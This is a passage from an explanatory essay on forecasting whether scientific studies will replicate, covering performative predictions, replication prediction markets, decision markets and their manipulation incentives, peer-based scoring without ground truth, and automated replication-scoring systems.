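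Proper scoring rules do not solve this problem. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on them assumes a forecast cannot affect what it predicts. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of passing a paper, but seeing a forecast moves that chance halfway towards the forecast. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 60% leaves her chance at 60% and expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A forecaster who says 100% raises her chance to 80% and expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.20. The exaggerated forecast scores better, makes her verdicts easier to predict, and gives the paper a better chance of passing than it deserves.

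Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this problem is general. When forecasts can influence outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster would believe after making it. In their simplified simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small, but a mistake might then cost a forecaster millions of dollars at some probabilities and a few cents at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. Markets do better if each trader has little influence on the price. That would help when a judge sees only an average of many forecasts, but one persuasive comment can still change her conclusion a lot.

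How much a suggestion changes a judge's answers depends on the judge and the task. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect on online workers who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the majority decided which labels applied. The majority agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels when the workers were unaided, and with 81% to 87% when they saw those labels as suggestions. GPT-4's accuracy (its average F1 score) rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the assisted answers replaced the unaided ones as the standard, although its labels were the same. The workers were no faster with the suggestions, but they felt more confident.

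Van Nostrand was probably harder to sway than those workers, who were not experts, had an ambiguous task and saw proposed answers, whereas she first saw only edited evidence. But if the judge in an audit reads the prediction first, it could sway her and make a poor predictor look good. Organisers can check for this by hiding all the forecasters' material in a random share of the audits. If the forecasts are noticeably more accurate when the judge has seen the material, it is either swaying her or helping her find the truth, and organisers would need an independent source of correct answers to know which.

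In July 2020, Ought's *Competition* made persuasion part of the task. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, spent about 30 minutes estimating when a majority of researchers working on human-level AI would agree with certain safety concerns. Participants could post arguments to change his mind and predict what he would think after reading them all. One $200 prize went to the best prediction, and another went to a commenter chosen by lottery, with better odds for those who had changed his thinking more. Ought imagined that in regular use Shah would study the arguments in depth only one time in ten, and otherwise skim them and adopt the predicted view as his own.

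Shah changed his forecast only a little, raising the probability that a majority already agreed from 0.1% to 3% and the probability that this would happen after 2100 or never from 35% to 40%. The winner, Ethan Perez, started from Shah's original estimate, assumed that it would change little, and adjusted it according to how many comments pointed each way and how many votes they had. Perez moved the probability for "after 2100 or never" in the wrong direction, but by less than the other entrants did. His method was a sensible way to predict Shah, though it relied heavily on the popularity of the comments. If this had been one of the nine unaudited cases, Shah would have adopted a view shaped partly by those votes without checking whether the popular arguments were sound.

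## Prediction markets on which studies will replicate

Forecasters could influence both Van Nostrand and Shah by giving them evidence and arguments. They have much less influence over a *replication*, in which researchers repeat a published study with new data to see whether the result holds. The team fixes its method and its criterion for success in advance, and the new data determine the verdict. Since 2012, several groups have set up prediction markets in which scientists bet on replications before the results come out. These markets cover far more verdicts than the eight in Van Nostrand's case.

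### How a replication succeeds or fails

A replication team usually takes one claim from a paper, follows the original method as closely as it can, and recruits a larger sample. Most of the early projects counted a replication as successful if it found an effect in the same direction as the original, with a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as strong if there were no effect at all.)

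A true hypothesis can easily fail this test, though false positives are rare. The outcome depends on the replication's *statistical power*, the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Two of the early projects aimed for about 90% power to detect an effect as large as the one in the original paper. But published effects tend to be too large, because researchers mostly publish significant results, and small studies often reach significance only when chance has inflated the effect. If the true effect is half the published size, a replication planned with 90% power has only about a 37% chance of success, by the usual normal approximation. In that case, even a trader who knew that the effect was real and how big it was should bet that the replication would fail.

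### How the market sets a price

*Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) describes the first of these markets. Traders bought and sold contracts that paid $1 if a study replicated and nothing if it did not. Someone who thinks a study has a 70% chance of replicating expects to profit by buying at 60 cents, and someone who thinks it has a 50% chance expects to profit by selling at that price. The price is therefore a rough collective estimate of the probability that the study will replicate, although it also depends on how much money each trader has and is willing to risk.

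With only a few dozen traders per study, a buyer might wait a long time for a seller. The organisers therefore used an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade, at the price

*P* = exp(*s*/*b*) / (exp(*s*/*b*) + 1).

Here *s* is the number of contracts the program has sold minus those it has bought back. The *liquidity parameter*, *b*, controls how many contracts it takes to move the price. When *s* is zero, the price is 0.5.

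Suppose *b* is 10 and a trader wants to move the price from 0.5 to 0.7. She has to buy 10 × ln(0.7/0.3), or about 8.5 contracts. The price rises as she buys, so she pays about 60 cents per contract on average and 5.1 dollars in total. If the study replicates, her contracts pay 8.5 dollars and she gains 3.4. If it doesn't, she loses the 5.1.

Her gain equals 10 × ln(0.7/0.5), and her loss corresponds to 10 × ln(0.3/0.5). The market pays her ten times the amount by which she improved the forecast's logarithmic score, which the organisers also used for Van Nostrand's forecasters. So this market maker gives traders the same incentive as a proper scoring rule. If she believes 70%, moving the price to 0.7 earns her 0.82 dollars on average. Stopping at 0.6 would earn 0.61, and moving it to 0.9 would lose 0.71.

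The organiser pays for any improvement in the forecast, up to a limit. Starting from a price of 0.5, the market maker can lose at most *b* × ln 2, which is about $6.90 in this example. Dreber and colleagues set *b* at 100, so they risked at most about $69 per study, and a trader who put her whole $100 allowance into one study could move its price from 50% to 82%. The allowances of the 92 active traders came to $9,200, or roughly $210 for each of the 44 studies, not counting the traders' time.

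### The first four projects

The traders in that first market were psychologists, from graduate students to professors, and they bet on studies in the Reproducibility Project: Psychology. Replication teams finished 41 of the 44 studies in time. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the market was right about 29 of the 41, or 71%. Before trading began, the same people had estimated each study's chance of replicating in a survey, and their average estimate was right for 23 of 40.

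Three more replication projects ran similar markets. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the forecasts from all four, for a total of 103 findings. The markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%. The correlation between market prices and outcomes was 0.58, but results varied a good deal between projects. The table's correlations for individual projects compare the ranking of prices with the outcomes.

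| Project | Findings | Replicated | Mean price | Markets correct | Surveys correct | Rank correlation, price and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 0.56 | 70% | 58% | 0.42 |
| Experimental Economics Replication Project | 18 | 61% | 0.75 | 61% | 61% | 0.30 |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 0.64 | 75% | 67% | 0.76 |
| Social Science Replication Project | 21 | 62% | 0.63 | 86% | 86% | 0.84 |
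| All four | 103 | 49% | 0.63 | 73% | 66% | 0.57 |

In the economics project, the market did no better than someone who predicted that every finding would replicate. The markets did best in the social science project, which covered experiments published in *Science* and *Nature*.

Statistical power may explain part of this difference. The psychology and economics projects had 90% power to detect the original effect. The social science project collected more data whenever a first attempt failed, until it had 90% power to detect an effect half as large. Many Labs 2 ran each study in many laboratories, which gave it enough power to require a p-value below 0.0001. Prices matched outcomes much more closely in these last two projects, perhaps because chance, which forecasters cannot predict, decided fewer of their results. But the projects also differed in their subjects, their forecasters and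 how they selected findings, and four projects are too few to tell which of these differences mattered.

Dreber and colleagues made a similar point about findings that failed to replicate despite a high market price. They suggested that in some of those cases the replication may have gone wrong and the original finding may be sound. They recommended replicating such studies again.

Low prices predicted failure much more reliably than high prices predicted success. Only three of the 31 findings that the markets priced below 50% replicated, while about a third of the other 72 failed. Low power may again be part of the reason, since it makes true findings fail far more often than it makes false ones succeed.

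Markets were only slightly better than surveys. The difference between 73% and 66% could easily be due to chance, but the markets' average error was also smaller (0.38 against 0.42), and that difference was statistically significant. Market prices and average survey answers were highly correlated (0.85). About 65% of the total reduction in error during trading happened in the first hour, although the markets stayed open for around two weeks.

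It is harder to show that either method predicts replication better than the original paper's p-value. Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, compared with 28% for those with higher p-values. I estimate from these rates that predicting replication only for the first group would have been right for about 73% of the findings, the same as the markets. The rule did worse than the market in the first project, with 26 correct predictions out of 41 against the market's 29, according to Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* (2021). Twardy (2021), who led a later forecasting team, noted that a simple p-value model does nearly as well as the markets but makes different predictions. If so, combining the two might improve on both.

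### Three thousand papers and 37 replications

In the early projects, researchers set out to replicate every study in the market, so the forecasts saved no work. Dreber and colleagues suggested opening markets on many studies and then replicating a random few, as in Gooen's scheme, or using the prices to decide which studies to replicate. The SCORE programme (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) came much closer to forecasting every study and replicating only a few. It began in 2019 with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

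*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) reports how two SCORE teams forecast the replicability of 3,000 papers. The Replication Markets team used markets and surveys that paid participants for accuracy. The repliCATS team had small groups discuss each paper and then combined their estimates mathematically. Mody and colleagues compared the forecasts with 37 independent, high-powered replications, about one for every 80 papers.

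Replication Markets had a median accuracy of 73%, and repliCATS had 68%. Both teams had a median AUC of 0.76, which means that a randomly chosen paper that replicated has a 76% chance of having a higher forecast than a randomly chosen paper that did not, compared with 50% for guessing.

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the press release for the programme, gives higher figures of 76% and 78% "by best performing metric". These match the top of the ranges that Mody and colleagues report, 68% to 76% for Replication Markets and 59% to 78% for repliCATS. The press release lists repliCATS first, so it seems to have swapped the two teams' figures. The ranges probably reflect different ways of combining the individual forecasts. The repliCATS team used 38 such methods, according to *repliCATS-SCORE*, a description of its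 data. The median is a fairer guide to future accuracy, because nobody could have known beforehand which method would perform best.

All these differences are small, because with 37 verdicts an accuracy of 68% means 25 correct forecasts, 73% means 27, and 78% means 29. The margin of error on 73% is about 14 percentage points either way, so these results cannot show whether the forecasts were better or worse than those of the early markets. Twardy, whose team ran Replication Markets, had thought 80 to 90% should be possible, partly because the early markets were one-off events that gave traders no feedback to learn from.

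The replications were also only partly a random audit. SCORE selected its papers at random, but a replication went ahead only if it was feasible and researchers with the right skills and equipment wanted to do it (Tyner and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*). Psychology papers made up 24% of those selected and 35% of those replicated. If papers that are easy to replicate are also easier or harder to forecast, forecasting accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy on the rest.

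SCORE also tried three automated systems, which did not consistently predict which claims would replicate.

### Do experts predict better?

Another part of SCORE tested whether forecasters need experience. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) compared 88 beginners, nearly all undergraduates, with 98 more experienced people, mostly graduate students and researchers. They judged 100 claims about the pandemic from papers not yet peer reviewed. Each person read a paper and gave a private estimate, then saw the group's estimates and reasons, discussed them, and gave a second private estimate. Researchers completed 29 high-powered replications.

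After discussion, beginners classified 69% of claims correctly and experienced participants 61%. Scoring each group's average forecast instead gave 66% and 64%. Since 19 of the 29 claims replicated, someone who predicted that every claim would replicate would also have scored 66%. The correlations between forecasts and outcomes were weak, at 0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced participants, and with 29 outcomes neither is distinguishable from zero.

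The experienced group did far better on a quiz about statistics and research methods, but neither quiz scores nor experience with replication research reliably predicted accuracy. Few of them could have been experts on the studies' subjects, which included Italian humour during lockdown, but subject expertise has not reliably helped either. When Dreber and colleagues gave more weight to self-rated experts, the survey's accuracy fell from 58% to 50%. The COVID-19 paper also describes an earlier survey of cancer researchers who averaged about 90 publications. They were right only 30% of the time about five mouse studies, none of which replicated. Organisers looking for good forecasters would probably learn more from people's past scores than from their credentials.

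The most recent market, reported in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), also had mixed results. It covered well-known findings in social psychology and decision making that students at the University of Hong Kong tried to replicate. The market and the survey each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly (64%), while predicting success every time would have gotten 16 right. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69. It was 0.08 in the first round of 12 studies and 0.56 in the second round of 16, a difference that could be chance. Eight of the studies had complicated success criteria that combined several results, which may have made them harder to predict.

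### Forecasters are usually too optimistic

In the pooled data, the average market price was 63%, while 49% of the findings replicated. Chandrashekar and colleagues found a similar gap, with an average price of 70% and a replication rate of 57%. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compared market prices with a statistical formula on 70 replicated studies and also found that prices were too high on average.

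Part of this may come from traders confusing the probability that an effect is real with the probability that a replication will detect it. A trader who is 63% sure that an effect is real should give a lower probability of detection, especially if the published effect is inflated. The markets were closest to the true rate in the social science project, whose replications had enough power to find much smaller effects.

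Subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast can correct this kind of error in one set of studies and make the average forecast less accurate in another. The pooled prices were about 13 percentage points too high on average. Subtracting 13 points from the forecasts for the 28 Hong Kong studies would have lowered their average from 70% to 57%, exactly the observed rate. But the experienced forecasters of the COVID-19 claims predicted an average rate of 65%, which was almost exactly right, and the same correction would have lowered it to 52%.

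Across these six sets of studies, average forecasts ranged from 56% to 75%, while actual replication rates ranged from 38% to 66%. A correction learned from one set can therefore fail on the next, which is a good reason to audit a random sample of each new set. If the replication rate is near 50%, 30 audits would measure it only to within about 18 percentage points either way, and getting to within 10 points would take about 100.

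### What a price tells a reader and what a replication adds

A market price is a forecast of whether a study will replicate, but most readers want to know whether its hypothesis is true. Dreber and colleagues estimated the probability that each hypothesis was true from the market prices and the statistical power of each study. They estimated that the typical hypothesis in their sample had a 9% chance of being true before anyone tested it and a 56% chance after the original paper reported a significant result.

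Suppose a reader starts from that 56%, and the replication has 90% power. If the hypothesis is false, there is a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the right direction. The probability that the replication succeeds is then

0.56 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 0.025 = 0.515,

so a well-informed market would price the contract at about 52 cents. If the replication succeeds, the probability that the hypothesis is true rises to 0.504/0.515, or 98%. If it fails, the probability drops to 0.056/0.485, or 12%. The price of 52 cents is compatible with either result, and a reader who sees it still has to treat the hypothesis as little better than a coin flip.

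More extreme prices are more useful. By the same calculation, the lowest price in the first market, 13%, implies a 12% chance that the hypothesis is true, and a reader might reasonably stop pursuing it without waiting for a replication. The highest price, 88%, implies a 98% chance, as high as after a successful replication in the example. But this holds only if traders are right to be so confident, and the record of high prices gives good reason to doubt that they are.

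Brier scores give a rough comparison of how much uncertainty markets and replications remove. Someone who knew only that 49% of the pooled findings replicated, and gave each finding that probability, would score 0.25. The averages, spread and correlation that Gordon and colleagues report imply a score of about 0.19 for the markets, or 0.17 after subtracting 13 percentage points from every price. Prices therefore removed between a quarter and a third of the uncertainty about whether findings would replicate. In the example above, running the replication would reduce the reader's expected Brier score on the hypothesis itself from 0.25 to 0.06, removing about three quarters of the uncertainty.

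Chandrashekar and colleagues similarly concluded that forecasts complement replications more than they replace them. Prices at this level of accuracy can help a funder decide which findings to check first, but they can't reliably show whether a particular finding is sound, especially when the price is high.

### Replication is only a partial measure

Even a perfect forecast of whether a study will replicate would be limited by the criterion used to judge replication. Tyner and colleagues attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, and 49% of the papers replicated by the usual criterion of a significant result in the same direction. The median effect, measured as a correlation, shrank from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. They also applied 12 other criteria, where the data allowed, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The rate was lowest when the original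 effect had to fall inside the replication's confidence interval, and highest when they pooled the old and new data, which favours success because the original result counts as part of the evidence.

*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) tested these criteria on simulated studies resembling SCORE's. With typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often contained too little information for a reliable conclusion under any of the criteria. A forecast that disagrees with a single replication may therefore still be correct.

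A replication also tests only one way in which research can fail. SCORE checked some papers for *reproducibility* (whether the same data and analysis give the same result) and *robustness* (whether other researchers get a similar result when they analyse the same data in their own reasonable ways). *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) found that these two measures and replicability agreed only weakly with one another. The three pairwise correlations were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, although the one between reproducibility and robustness is unreliable because researchers chose papers for the robustness test partly based on whether they had passed the reproducibility test. Replicability also correlated only modestly with the human and machine forecasts of it, with a median correlation of 0.23.

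These measures can all be useful despite their low agreement, because they detect different faults. A study can fail to reproduce because of a coding error and still describe a real effect that new data would confirm. A misleading questionnaire can produce the same wrong answer every time, so the finding replicates even though the conclusion is false. Traders paid according to replication results have no reason to lower their price for such a flaw, even if they notice it. An organiser who cares about these flaws would have to pay for forecasts of a different evaluation, such as a careful expert review, and audit those forecasts separately.

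## A market that chooses which studies to replicate

In the early markets, researchers had already chosen which studies to replicate. If they cannot replicate everything, they can use the market prices to choose. Robin Hanson proposed such markets in 1999 and called them *decision markets*. Because prices affect which studies are replicated, traders have some control over which of their bets are settled, and a trader can sometimes profit by posting a price they do not believe.

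In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues ran such a market on 41 experiments, with a payment rule designed to keep traders honest. The experiments were all published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2015 and 2018, and their participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The 162 traders were researchers and doctoral students. Each received 100 tokens, worth $50, and they traded for two weeks in November 2021.

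The traders knew in advance that the organisers would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17. The 26 replications took until October 2023. The organisers did not replicate the remaining 15 studies.

### How a false price can pay

A bet on a study can be settled only if someone replicates the study. If the organisers had replicated only the 24 studies at the extremes, traders would have had little reason to bet on studies likely to finish in the middle, even if they knew something important about them.

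Traders might also manipulate prices to get a particular study chosen. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who uses a market to choose between two software developers. An expert whose only new information is about the weaker developer can profit by lowering the market's estimate of the stronger one, so that the manager hires the developer the expert has bet on.

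The same trick works with replications. Suppose a funder will replicate whichever of two studies has the lower price, and will cancel and refund all bets on the other. Study A trades at 40% and study B at 30%. A trader thinks that B's price is right but that A has a 60% chance of replicating. If she only moves A's price to 60%, the funder replicates B and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B's price up to 65%, the funder replicates A. With the market maker from the early markets, she expects to gain about $8 on A, and her bets on B are refunded, so the false price costs her nothing. The funder wanted to test the more doubtful study but ends up testing the other one, and B's price is more than twice what it should be. The trick requires her to trade late enough that nobody corrects B's price before the market closes.

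### Dividing the payment by the chance of selection

The remedy is to give every study some chance of selection, whatever its price, and to divide each payment by that chance. If a study has a chance *d* of selection and a forecast would normally earn *s*, the organiser pays *s*/*d* when the study is selected. The average payment is *d* × *s*/*d* = *s*, so traders cannot raise it by changing which study gets selected. Gooen's scheme also needed larger payments to make up for rare audits, but here the chance varies between studies and depends on the prices.

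Suppose the funder in the example instead replicates the lower-priced study 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The trader expects to gain $8 on A whether or not she changes B's price. But moving B to 65% now costs her about $25 in expectation, because the funder will sometimes replicate B and charge her for the bad forecast.

The choice of studies has to be partly random. Othman and Sandholm showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that no scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts from a series of experts if the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues extended this result to every rule that gives some option no chance of being chosen. Two traders who disagree only about a study that will never be selected earn the same amount if they make the same reports, so no payment can make each of them strictly prefer to report their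 own belief about it.

In the market on the 41 experiments, studies in the top and bottom groups were certain to be replicated, so each correct share paid one token. A study in the middle group had a 2/17 chance of being replicated, so a correct share paid 17/2 = 8.5 tokens if the organisers drew that study and nothing if they didn't, with no refunds. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) had worked out this version, in which people trade shares, and showed that it gives traders the same average payoff as the version with refunds.

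The individual payoffs are much more erratic, though. Suppose a trader believes that a study in the middle group has a 70% chance of replicating and buys a share that pays if it does. On average she will receive

2/17 × 0.7 × 8.5 = 0.70 tokens,

exactly what she would expect if the replication were certain to happen. But she has only an 8% chance of receiving anything. Wang and Pfeiffer compare the extra risk to buying a lottery ticket at a fair price.

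The honesty proofs assume that traders care only about their average payoff. A cautious trader might avoid studies that seem likely to end up in the middle group, or try to push them to one of the ends, where payment is certain. The proofs also cover each forecast only on its own, so they do not rule out misleading other traders early and profiting from their mistakes later, which is also a problem in ordinary prediction markets. Holzmeister and colleagues did not run a second market without the random draws or the larger payments, so we cannot tell from their results how much either one improved the traders' honesty.

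The less likely a study is to be selected, the more money the organiser risks losing. A market maker that can lose at most $69 on a study must be prepared to lose about $690 if the chance of selection is one in ten, and $6,900 if it is one in a hundred. The share-trading version can be worse, because many traders may buy shares in the same study and every winning share pays the multiplied amount. Wang and Pfeiffer show that the organiser cannot cap this loss in advance, and suggest that outside insurers could take on some of it. In the market on the 41 experiments, the fixed allowance of 100 tokens per trader kept the risk manageable.

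The random draw also has to be credible. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager is unlikely to hire the slower developer because of a lottery, and traders who doubt that the organiser will honour the draw have the same incentives as they would without it. Even a credible draw sometimes makes the decision maker take an option that the forecasts rate as worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes mechanisms that avoid this problem by removing the random choice. Random choice suits replication much better than hiring, because a funder still learns something useful from replicating a randomly drawn study, while hiring the wrong person is mostly a loss for the manager.

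### How well the prices did

The table gives the results by group. The middle group's mean price follows from the averages Holzmeister and colleagues report for the other two groups and for all 41 studies.

| Group | Studies | Mean price | Replications run | Succeeded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest prices | 12 | 87% | 12 | 10 (83%) | 52% to 98% |
| Middle | 17 | 57% | 2 | 0 | – |
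| Lowest prices | 12 | 30% | 12 | 4 (33%) | 10% to 65% |

The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.71. By the strict standard the team had set in advance, this was only "suggestive evidence" that prices predict replication. The team had expected about 0.67, partly because they were replicating the studies with the most extreme prices. Leaving out studies with middling prices normally makes a correlation stronger, so 0.51 is a little less impressive than the 0.58 from the four early projects, although the interval also includes 0.58.

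Prices were close to the actual success rates for both the highest-priced and lowest-priced studies, and these traders were less overoptimistic than earlier ones. The retested studies had an average price of 58.5%, and 54% of them replicated. Low prices were a less reliable sign of failure than before. Four of the 12 lowest-priced studies replicated, compared with three of the 31 that the early markets had priced below 50%, though with so few studies the difference could be chance.

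Before trading, the same people had estimated each study's chance of replicating in a survey that did not pay them for accuracy. Their average answers did nearly as well as the market. They had a correlation of 0.48 with outcomes and a Brier score of 0.20, against 0.19 for the market. The market's errors were somewhat smaller on average (0.35 against 0.42). Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that simple polls may be a good alternative because they take much less work to run. A poll also avoids false prices, since nobody's earnings depend on which studies get chosen, but it gives people less reason to think hard about their answers.

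How well the prices ranked the studies also depends on what counts as a successful replication. Traders were betting on a significant effect in the original direction. When the team tested whether the new effect size was statistically compatible with the original one, six of the 12 highest-priced studies failed, compared with only three of the 12 lowest-priced ones. The prices would therefore have been a poor guide for a funder who cared about this test, which is easier to pass when the original study was small and its estimate imprecise.

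### Two verdicts for seventeen studies

Both of the studies that the organisers drew from the middle group failed to replicate. Their prices averaged about 63%. If those prices were right, there was roughly a 14% chance that both would fail, which is too high for the failures to suggest that the market was wrong. The two failures are also very weak evidence about the other 15 studies. Even if 13 of the 17 would have replicated, the organisers would have had a 4% chance of drawing two failures.

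This uncertainty carries over to the full set of 41. The 54% success rate among the replicated studies is a poor estimate for the whole set, because prices determined most of the selection. Statisticians can correct for this by counting each randomly drawn study 8.5 times, the same number by which the organisers multiplied the payments. The corrected estimate is

(10 + 4 + 8.5 × 0) / 41 = 34%.

The estimate would have been 55% if one of the two draws had succeeded, and 76% if both had. The method is right on average over many possible draws, but an estimate that moves by 21 percentage points when the result of a single study changes is not very useful.

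The organisers could have learned more about the mid-priced studies from the same number of replications, 26, by choosing the eight highest-priced studies, the eight lowest-priced, and ten at random from the other 25. Shares in the middle group would then have paid 2.5 tokens instead of 8.5, and the organisers could have measured that group's replication rate to within about 25 percentage points. They concentrated on the extremes to have the best chance of detecting a link between prices and outcomes.

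Holzmeister and colleagues point out that a funder looking for false findings could replicate the lowest-priced studies and at least one random study. With 12 of the lowest-priced studies and one drawn at random from the other 29, each correct share in the random study would have to pay 29 tokens. They also suggest replicating studies with prices near 50%, where a clear result would change people's beliefs the most. For a funder who uses prices to decide what to check, a forecast is probably least able to replace a replication in those studies. Their own market left most of them unreplicated.

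### Paying forecasters when no verdict will arrive

Dividing by the chance of selection works only if that chance is above zero. Some questions, such as how many lives a rejected policy would have saved, will never get a verdict, and others will get one too late to pay the traders. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a replication market whose organisers settled the bets at the final market prices because the replications were running late. The prices correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes. But the traders had expected the replications to settle their bets, so this does not show how they would have behaved if they had known that the bets would be settled at the final prices.

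Organisers can instead score forecasters against each other's predictions. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two separate groups, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Someone who expects the other group to research a question carefully has good reason to do the same, because the best way to predict a careful group's forecast is to work out the right answer.

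In their first study, they randomly assigned forecasters to different scoring methods on questions whose answers could be checked. People scored against other forecasters were as accurate as people scored against the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group that was not scored for accuracy. In the second study, "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, estimated how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Karger and colleagues judged that the resulting ranking of policies held up well in hindsight. This is weaker evidence than the first study's, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies that were not adopted.

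Rewarding agreement can also lead people to agree on a lazy answer. In an example from the same paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If each expects the others to give one of these answers, no one gains by giving a different one. They no longer have a reason to settle on a lazy answer if Bob and Charlie know that at least one participant always works hard, the prize is worth the effort, and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same number.

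Private information causes more trouble. Suppose a forecaster has found a damning article in a language that few people read. If the other group doesn't know about it, she will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the whole team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. But if each person has a 1% chance, the team misses it 61% of the time, and her knowledge would be most useful in those cases.

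Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a sequence of forecasters instead of two groups. Each person sees all the earlier forecasts and adds one of their own, after which the market ends with some fixed probability. The final forecast then takes the place of the verdict. Everyone except the last few people earns an amount that depends on how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, as judged by the final one. If someone moves the forecast from 50% to 70% and the final forecast is 80%, their score is

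0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.17.

If the final forecast is back at 50%, they score −0.09.

The last few forecasters get a flat fee because they could otherwise profit by influencing the final forecaster. The rule for paying the others pays more for confident agreement than for hesitant agreement, so it would give someone forecasting just before the end a reason to exaggerate. Earlier forecasters have less to gain from exaggerating, because several people with new information forecast after them, which mostly removes their influence.

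Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof needs some demanding assumptions:

- Everyone is rational, cares only about their average payment, and knows that the others do too.
- They all start from the same beliefs.
- Each person's information leads to a distinctive forecast, so that later forecasters can work out what the person knew.
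- Nobody's information is worthless or decisive.
- Once the true answer is fixed, one person's information says nothing further about what another person has seen.

The last assumption often fails, because forecasters read the same papers and talk to the same people. Suppose each of ten forecasters has a clue that is twice as likely to turn up if a study will replicate as if it won't. Starting from even odds, ten separate clues would justify odds of 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. If all ten have seen the same clue, the odds should be only 2 to 1, or 67%. A final forecaster who mistakes it for ten clues will say 99.9%, and the market will pay everyone who pushed the forecast too high. The honesty proofs for ordinary prediction markets rely on the same assumption about separate information, but those markets eventually score forecasts against the real outcome, which penalises overconfidence.

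Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If everyone repeated the first number, they would earn nothing, but nobody could earn more by being the only one to report a different number. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that tests of related methods have been limited, with mixed results.

Even a small chance that a study will be replicated changes what a well-informed dissenter should report. Suppose one forecaster has noticed signs of fraud and thinks a study has a 10% chance of replicating, while all the others say 70%. If the organisers penalise the squared distance from the others' median, she gets no penalty for reporting 70% and a penalty of 0.36 for reporting 10%. Suppose they instead replicate one study in a hundred at random, penalise the squared distance from the result (1 if the study replicates, 0 if it doesn't), and multiply that penalty by 100. She then expects an average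 penalty of 0.09 for reporting 10% and 0.45 for reporting 70%.

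## Automated predictions of replication

Even a simple poll takes researchers' time, because they have to read each paper before predicting whether it will replicate. A program could score thousands of papers for almost nothing. So SCORE, which collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers, also had three teams build automated systems.

### Three ways to score a paper

Synthetic Markets, from Pennsylvania State University, is a prediction market whose traders are small programs, or bots. *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version.

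1. Software extracts 41 features from each paper, including its p-values, sample size, number of authors, citations and the standing of its journal.
2. Each bot starts with some cash and buys only one kind of contract, either "will replicate" or "will not replicate". It buys when a paper's features fall within a certain range, which shifts as the price changes.
3. The closing price of "will replicate" becomes the paper's score.
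4. In training, the bots trade on papers with known replication results. The software keeps the bots that make a profit, adds altered copies of them, and deletes the rest.

If a paper is too unlike the training papers, no bot trades and the paper gets no score. In a test on 192 papers from earlier replication projects, the system scored only 68 and classified about 89% of those correctly. If it had guessed at random on the other 124, its accuracy on the full set would have been about 64%. The 89% is therefore not comparable with the 73% for the early human markets, which had a price for every finding.

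MACROSCORE, from the University of Southern California, also used the connections between papers. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing scientific research papers with knowledge graphs*, built a network that linked papers to their authors and cited work, and included details such as sample sizes and effect sizes. According to Cohen's *The Reproducibility Crisis in Science*, the network drew on more than 250 million papers, and combining its links with features of the text worked much better than using either alone. On its website, *Scoring Scientific Research*, the project also promised techniques to prevent gaming, an obvious risk for a system that uses citations and co-authors.

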